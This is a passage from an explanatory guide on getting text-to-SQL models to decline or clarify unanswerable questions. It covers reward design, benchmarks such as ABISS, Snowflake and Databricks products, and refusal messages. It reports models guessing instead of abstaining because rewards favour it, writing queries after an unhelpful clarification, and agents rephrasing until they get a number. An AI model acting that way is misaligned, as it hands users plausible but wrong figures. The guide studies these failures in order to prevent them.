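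The team's success is hard to transfer because they trained on the test questions themselves, although a hospital could do something similar with questions collected from its users. The pseudo-labels come from the model, so questions it wrongly refuses enter the training data as unanswerable. Questions it fails to recognize as unanswerable, like the one on one-year mortality, never enter. The filter for empty results also rejects every question whose correct answer is an empty list.

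### Why common training rewards discourage abstention

Many newer text-to-SQL models learn by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each training question, software scores them, and training makes replies with above-average scores more likely. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), a query earns up to 1 point if its result matches the reference result, and otherwise 0. Suppose the model's query is correct with probability q:

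- Writing the query earns q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q on average.
- Abstaining earns 0.

Abstaining can never earn more, even if q is 1%. Unanswerable questions don't correct this, because they have no reference result to match. Every reply to such a question earns 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from it.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Reward Blindness* that if replies with and without an error earn the same average reward, training gives the model no systematic push to avoid that error. In their simulation, unnecessary joins that never changed a query's result stayed at 20% after 2,000 training steps, while errors in filter conditions, most of which did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. They studied SQL errors, not abstention, but the same reasoning applies when a wrong query and a refusal both earn zero reward.

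Some reward schemes make refusing score worse than guessing. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) gives 0 for a wrong result and −1 for a reply in the wrong format, which would presumably include a refusal. Jian and colleagues gave partial reward for wrong queries that ran, which has the same effect.

The simplest remedy is to give the model a reward r for abstaining. Writing a query is then better only if its chance of being right, q, is greater than r. With r = 0.3, a model with a 20% chance of being right does better to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward for general reasoning problems, and developers can raise or lower it to change how often the model abstains. With a fixed reward, however, a model that finds most questions hard may learn to refuse nearly all of them. To prevent this in agents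 that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets r for each question from the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, and adjusts r during training.

If developers know which training questions are unanswerable, they can reward a model only for justified refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small general-purpose model to refuse such questions and then name the missing information. In *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026), Tian, Shen and colleagues apply the idea to databases. At the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they started with checked questions and queries about car sales, then replaced precise terms with vague ones, deleted columns from the schema in the prompt, or asked for undefined figures, such as "High-Intent Leads". For each altered question, another model wrote the reasoning that leads to a clarification request or a refusal.

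The trained model, BAR-SQL, first imitated these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct SQL on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, it rewarded responses close in meaning to the reference refusal or request and penalized writing SQL. BAR-SQL averaged 91.48% on a benchmark that covers both tasks, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Tian and colleagues built that benchmark from the same company data and with the same alterations as the training set, so some of the lead must come from familiarity. The average also doesn't separate false refusals from faulty SQL. Still, the result is direct evidence that a reward can teach a text-to-SQL model to decline questions without a separate filter. A model trained this way on deleted columns may learn little about columns that exist but record something other than what the user asked for.

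### Combining a check with a marker

All of these checks can work alongside a marker. In the hospital's software, a classifier or probe would run before the prompt goes to the model. A confidence score, agreement check or review would come after the catalogue check and before the user sees a result. Each one can stop more wrong answers but also refuses some answerable questions, so the software should log which check caused each refusal.

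Few studies compare the marker combined with another check against the marker alone. Gundabathula and Kolar did so for agreement, and Song and colleagues did so for their confidence check, which was useful only at a low penalty. Both tests used models that are now old. Ren and colleagues compared their probe with a prompted refusal but did not run the two together. *SCARE* supplies a written query with every case, so its reviewers were not tested on the output of a model that had already declined some of the questions.

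How much combining two checks helps depends on how often both fail on the same question. If their failures were independent, a marker that misses 30% of unanswerable questions and a reviewer that misses 13% would both miss the same question about 4% of the time. The nine shared errors in PromptMind's test suggest the real figure would be higher. Giving the reviewer information that the first model lacked may help more than adding another model with the same prompt. For the one-year mortality question, that information could be the rule that staff never update `mortality_status`, or a few rows showing that no table records a date of death.

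## Telling the user that a question cannot be answered

After the hospital's software detects `CANNOT_ANSWER`, it has to show the administrator something in place of a result. A careless choice can still leave the administrator with a wrong answer. An empty table suggests that no patients died, and a zero suggests a one-year mortality rate of 0%, which is even further from the truth than 4%. "Something went wrong" suggests a temporary fault, so the administrator will probably keep asking, perhaps in different words, until the model writes a query.

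An interface can easily show an empty table for an unanswerable question by mistake, because the code that displays results may treat a missing result as a result with no rows. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* describes a similar case in Genie, a chat interface to company data. A question about data that the user has no permission to read "generates an empty response". A hospital administrator without access to the `follow_up` table could take this to mean that nobody died later. Naming the table would reveal that it exists, which may be a good reason to withhold its name. A sentence such as "Your account does not have access to all the data this question needs" prevents the misreading without naming the table.

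### A message for the one-year question

For the original database, without the `follow_up` table, the screen could show this:

```text
This database cannot give a one-year mortality rate for heart transplants.

It shows whether a patient died during the operation. It has no record
of later deaths.

You could ask: "In what percentage of heart transplants did the patient
die during surgery?"
```

The first line repeats the question so the administrator can check that the model interpreted it correctly. The next two separate what the database holds from what it lacks, which helps the administrator look elsewhere, for example in the transplant unit's own follow-up records. The suggested question includes the words "during surgery" because a looser one, such as "What is the mortality rate for heart transplants?", would return 4% and could lead to the original mistake again. The message leaves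 out the 4% because someone could copy it into a report without the explanation. The software should run its usual checks on each suggested question before showing it, so that a click doesn't lead to a second refusal.

A fixed phrase like `CANNOT_ANSWER` supplies none of this text. The hospital could switch to a prefix followed by a reason, or have the model write the explanation in a second call. A generic sentence would be simpler but of little use. Sullutrone and colleagues tested "The database does not contain the information needed to answer this question" as the response to every unanswerable question in ABISS. The graders, three language models that had been told what was missing, accepted it for over 96% of questions unrelated to the database, but for at most 9.2% of questions about missing tables, columns or links.

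A specific explanation can be false, for example if it states that a column is missing when the column exists. Software can check the names in an explanation against the database catalogue, but it can't check a statement about what a column means. For common gaps in the data, a person who knows the data could write the explanation once and store it.

The message should also match the reason for abstaining:

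| What happened | What the user should learn |
|---|---|
| The model returned the marker | What is missing, what the database holds, and a related question |
| The reply was malformed or contradictory, or the query used an unknown name | The system could not write a reliable query, but the data may exist |
| A later check rejected the query | The system has a query it cannot confirm, and an analyst can review it |
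| The database did not respond | The fault is probably temporary, and the user can try again |

If the software showed the first message in all four cases, it would often tell users that the hospital lacks data it has.

### Designs in use

Cortex Analyst, a text-to-SQL service from the data company Snowflake, classifies each question before writing any SQL. In an engineering post, Snowflake describes a classification agent with categories such as ambiguous questions, questions that are not about data, and data questions that SQL cannot answer. The agent rejects these and offers the user similar questions that the service can answer. Snowflake's launch announcement, *Cortex Analyst*, lists this behavior among four design principles.

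The current documentation, Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, shows how a refusal reaches other software. A reply consists of blocks of text, SQL or suggested questions. It never contains both SQL and suggestions, which rules out contradictory replies that contain both a refusal and a query. A separate field, `question_category`, records how the service classified the question. The documentation calls the block type `suggestion` in some places and `suggestions` in others, including the sample reply, so developers should test which spelling the service uses. A program that checks for the wrong one would find neither SQL nor suggestions and might show an empty screen.

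Customers can add their own rules for the classification step. Following the format in Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst*, the hospital could write:

```yaml
module_custom_instructions:
  question_categorization: |
    - If the question asks for an average age without a reference date,
      consider it UNCLEAR and ask whether the user means age at the
      operation or age today.
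    - Reject questions about deaths after surgery. Tell the user that the
      database records only deaths during the operation.
```

Since January 2026, customers have also been able to put such rules in the SQL command that defines a semantic view, a description of the data in business terms (Snowflake, *Specifying custom instructions in semantic views*, 2026). The second rule would catch the one-year mortality question, but only because somebody foresaw it. Without such a rule, the user might get a list of suggestions with no explanation of what is missing, and could pick a similar question without noticing the difference.

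According to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, Genie might ask a follow-up question or explain that it cannot answer from the information it has. For instance, if a user asks how many customers churned, Genie might need a definition of churn, which the user can type in. Users can also flag a response for review by a person who manages the data. A smaller tool, datasight, offers possible meanings as buttons. datasight's *Why clarifying questions appear* lists five kinds of ambiguity the tool checks for, such as "recent" without a date range or "largest" when several columns could measure size, but the list does not include missing data.

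These pages describe how the products are meant to work. Snowflake reports accuracy of about 90% or more from internal tests and customers' evaluations, but neither post gives the share of unanswerable questions that the classifier catches or of good questions that it rejects. It is also unclear whether rejected questions count towards the accuracy figure. Databricks publishes no rates on its page and advises users to check responses for errors. In *Improving Genie Space via text instructions*, a customer, michael365, reports that Genie very often ignored an instruction to ask before choosing a column for "weight" or "volume". A single complaint is little evidence of how common the problem is, but it is a reason to test such instructions before relying on them.

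### Asking is different from declining

A clarifying question works when the user can supply the answer, such as which average age they want. The user can't supply missing dates of death, so the system should explain why it can't answer the one-year mortality question. Sullutrone and colleagues also count questions with missing definitions as unanswerable, but a user may well know the hospital's rule for a "high-risk" operation, so it makes sense to ask for it once.

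ABISS tests whether models can distinguish these situations. Three open models wrote its 5,855 questions about 22 databases from BIRD and Spider, which then had to pass ten rounds of checks. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models on about 2,000 of the questions. A model could ask up to three clarifying questions before it had to write a query or explain why it couldn't. The three open models also played the user, who knew the intended meaning but revealed it only if the tested model asked about the actual ambiguity. Each ambiguous question appeared twice, with a different intended meaning each time.

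The table shows how often the final query was right for ambiguous questions:

| | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question given, no asking allowed | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Model's own guess at the type, asking allowed | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| Type of question given, asking allowed | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| Type of question given, meaning stated in advance | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The first row somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because the four largest open models declined 58% to 60% of the ambiguous questions when they could not ask. Many of their failures were therefore refusals, not wrong guesses. The other rows are more informative. After receiving a relevant reply, a model scored within three points of its accuracy with the meaning stated in advance. Most of the remaining loss came from dialogues in which the model never asked.

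Models often don't ask for clarification because they don't notice the ambiguity. They recognized 98% to 99% of answerable questions and 85% to 89% of unanswerable ones, but called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. They usually noticed a vague word like "recent" but seldom noticed a phrase like "professors and students in engineering", where "in engineering" may describe only the students. When models answered such questions without asking, they tended to choose the same meaning. On questions where at least five models had a clear preference, an average of 94% of those models preferred the same meaning, compared with 64% if each had chosen at random. Agreement among several models is therefore poor evidence that a question has only one meaning.

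When a question has two readings, the software can sometimes show both answers instead of asking the user which one they meant. For the average age of transplant patients, it could display one column headed "age at operation" and another headed "age today". In ABISS, queries that returned both readings made up 30% of the correct answers to questions in which a word matched two columns.

### Explaining what is missing

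Deciding to decline a question seems to be much harder for models than explaining why they can't answer it. When models relied on their own guess at the question type, they gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of the unanswerable questions on the BIRD databases. In most of the other cases, they wrote a query instead. When they did explain, the graders accepted at least 97% of the explanations, and two people who checked 200 of the graders' verdicts agreed with 95% of them.

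Definitions in the prompt help with that decision. For questions that needed outside knowledge, adding definitions and examples of each type raised the share with an acceptable explanation from 62.4% to 74.1% on the BIRD databases, and from 74.8% to 83.5% on the others. This supports listing the reasons for declining, as the hospital's prompt does. When models instead wrote a query for such a question, 64% of the queries used a number that was in neither the question nor the accompanying notes. One query, for example, treated a reputation of at least 1,000 as a "gold badge". Of all the queries written for such questions, 78% returned rows, so the user would have seen a plausible result.

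A model can also give a wrong answer without warning after it asks the user to clarify an unanswerable question. When models asked for clarification on some unanswerable questions, a simulated user replied with a fixed refusal to help. The models then wrote a query anyway in 51% of these dialogues, compared with 24% for the same questions when they had to respond at once. A model that gets no useful reply may treat the missing detail as the only obstacle and guess it. The instruction for a follow-up turn should therefore offer the marker again, as a repair prompt should.

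Real users sometimes give vague or mistaken replies or change their minds, which this simulated user never did. The experiment also cannot show whether people read an explanation, believe it or go back to guessing. Wang and colleagues' study of failed questions and Chen and colleagues' test with students involved people, but neither compared refusal messages. A hospital would therefore have to try its own wording on a few administrators and ask them afterwards what they think the database holds.

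### When a question is worth asking

A system that asks too many questions annoys users, who may start to click through them without reading. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) proposes asking only when the reply could change the result. In its example, a user wants total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and the amount of a pending order is missing. SQL skips the missing amount, so the query returns $100 whether or not it includes pending orders. If the pending amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it, and the system has to ask which one the user means. If the user has already asked for completed orders only, the missing amount doesn't matter.

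AskWise lists the possible readings of the question and the possible corrections to the data. Each pair of a reading i and a correction r has a result A(i, r), which the software finds by running the query on the corrected data. Two rules then decide what to do:

- Ask about a choice if two remaining pairs differ only in that choice and have different results.
- Return the result once all remaining pairs have the same one.

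Liang and colleagues tested the method on 120 artificial sales questions. Each had one choice about meaning and three about duplicate records, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Each combination served once as the truth, for a total of 1,920 dialogues:

| Policy | Questions per dialogue | Queries run | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, run one query | 0 | 1 | 580 |
| Ask everything, then run one query | 4 | 1 | 0 |
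| Ask as soon as a choice is shown to matter | 0.84 | 13.18 | 0 |

When the system asked no questions, 30% of its answers were wrong. Asking every question prevented these errors, but 79% of the questions made no difference to the answer. The third policy asked roughly three fewer questions and ran about 12 more queries, so it is the better choice if sparing the user one question is worth more than about four extra queries. That is likely when queries take milliseconds, but less likely when each one scans a large data warehouse.

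The perfect scores depend on truthful replies and a complete list of readings. The method also doesn't detect unanswerable questions. If every candidate query for the one-year mortality question used `mortality_status`, all of them would return 4%, and the software would show that number under the second rule, so it has to check for missing data first. Queries that return the same result now can also disagree later, when the data changes. In a separate test on pairs of queries for ambiguous questions, swapping two values in one column made 424 of 1,206 pairs disagree after they had agreed. A hospital that saves a query for a monthly report should therefore settle which reading it means, even if both return the same number today.

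The answer to a clarifying question can also raise another question. If the administrator wants the patients' average age today, the system needs to know whether to leave out patients who have died. The hospital's database records only deaths during surgery, so it cannot fully answer the clarified question. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models in dialogues where a second ambiguity depended on the reply to the first. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the right query in 35.9% of the dialogues. Models that asked more often were no better at finding the second ambiguity, so telling a model to ask more questions would probably not help much. Instead, the software could have the model check again after each reply whether the question is clear and whether the database can answer it.

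### When the reader is a program

A refusal may go to another program, such as an agent that needs a mortality figure for the hospital's annual report, and that program may keep asking until it gets SQL. If the text-to-SQL model declines an unanswerable question 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one query in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Exact repeats are not fully independent. When Sullutrone and colleagues' open models received the same prompt twice, their scores differed in only 4.1% of cases, though both runs used the same random seed. An agent that rewords the question has a better chance of getting a different reply.

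Some guidance also recommends rewording the question. *Genie Conversations*, an unofficial guide for developers, recommends that when Genie returns no SQL, calling programs check for a text response and rephrase the question with more detail instead of repeating it. That is good advice for an ambiguous question. For the one-year rate, it could lead an agent to ask for "the share of heart transplants with mortality status deceased", which returns 4%, and to report that figure as one-year mortality.

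A reply to a program should therefore distinguish the two cases in a fixed field:

```json
{
  "status": "unanswerable",
  "sql": null,
  "retry": false,
  "missing": "deaths after surgery",
  "available": "deaths during surgery"
}
```

For an ambiguous question, `status` would be "needs_clarification", and the reply would include a clarifying question for the user. The agent should pass the clarifying question to a person and not choose a meaning itself. The software should return a refusal as a normal response, because programs often retry automatically after a server error. It can also keep a list of the questions it has declined in the current task and give the same refusal to close variants, unless the user has added information.

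The calling agent's prompt should instruct it to report a refusal to the user rather than answer the question itself. If the agent is a general-purpose model, it might otherwise supply a national mortality rate from memory, much as gpt-oss-20B answered some hospital questions from general medical knowledge. Developers also need to test the whole system, since a rule may work differently inside an agent. Snowflake notes that an agent using Cortex Analyst interprets the customer's instructions directly and doesn't rely on keywords such as `UNCLEAR`, which still work when other software calls Cortex Analyst directly.

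### Using refusals to find gaps in the data

A log of refusals shows what users wanted and didn't get. Snowflake's *CORTEX_ANALYST_REQUESTS_V view* describes a log with the question, any SQL, the full response and the user's feedback. It also has a field that identifies requests from agents, which helps to avoid mistaking one agent's repeated requests for interest from many users. In Genie, managers can review all questions and answers in a monitoring tab, which Databricks recommends for finding the questions that Genie handles poorly. Such logs can contain sensitive details, such as a patient's name. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst administrator monitoring* lists the permissions needed to read Snowflake's logs.

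The hospital could group its refusals by reason once a month, with a different remedy for each group:

- If users ask for data that the hospital doesn't collect, the number of people asking helps to show whether collecting it is worthwhile. Frequent questions about survival would support creating the `follow_up` table.
- If a definition is missing, someone can add it to the prompt.
- If the database does hold the answer, the refusal was a mistake, and a better comment or example may prevent the next one.

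Some of this sorting can be automatic. Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes a feature that groups common questions that have no approved query yet and proposes queries for a person to review. This suits questions the database can answer, but when it can't answer one, a hurried reviewer might approve a plausible query on the wrong column, which the service would then use as a trusted example.

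Logged refusals also provide realistic examples of unanswerable questions, which a new prompt lacks. But they include only the questions that the model or a check caught. If the model answers the one-year mortality question with 4%, the log records a success. Someone who knows the data should therefore also read a random sample of answered questions and their queries.
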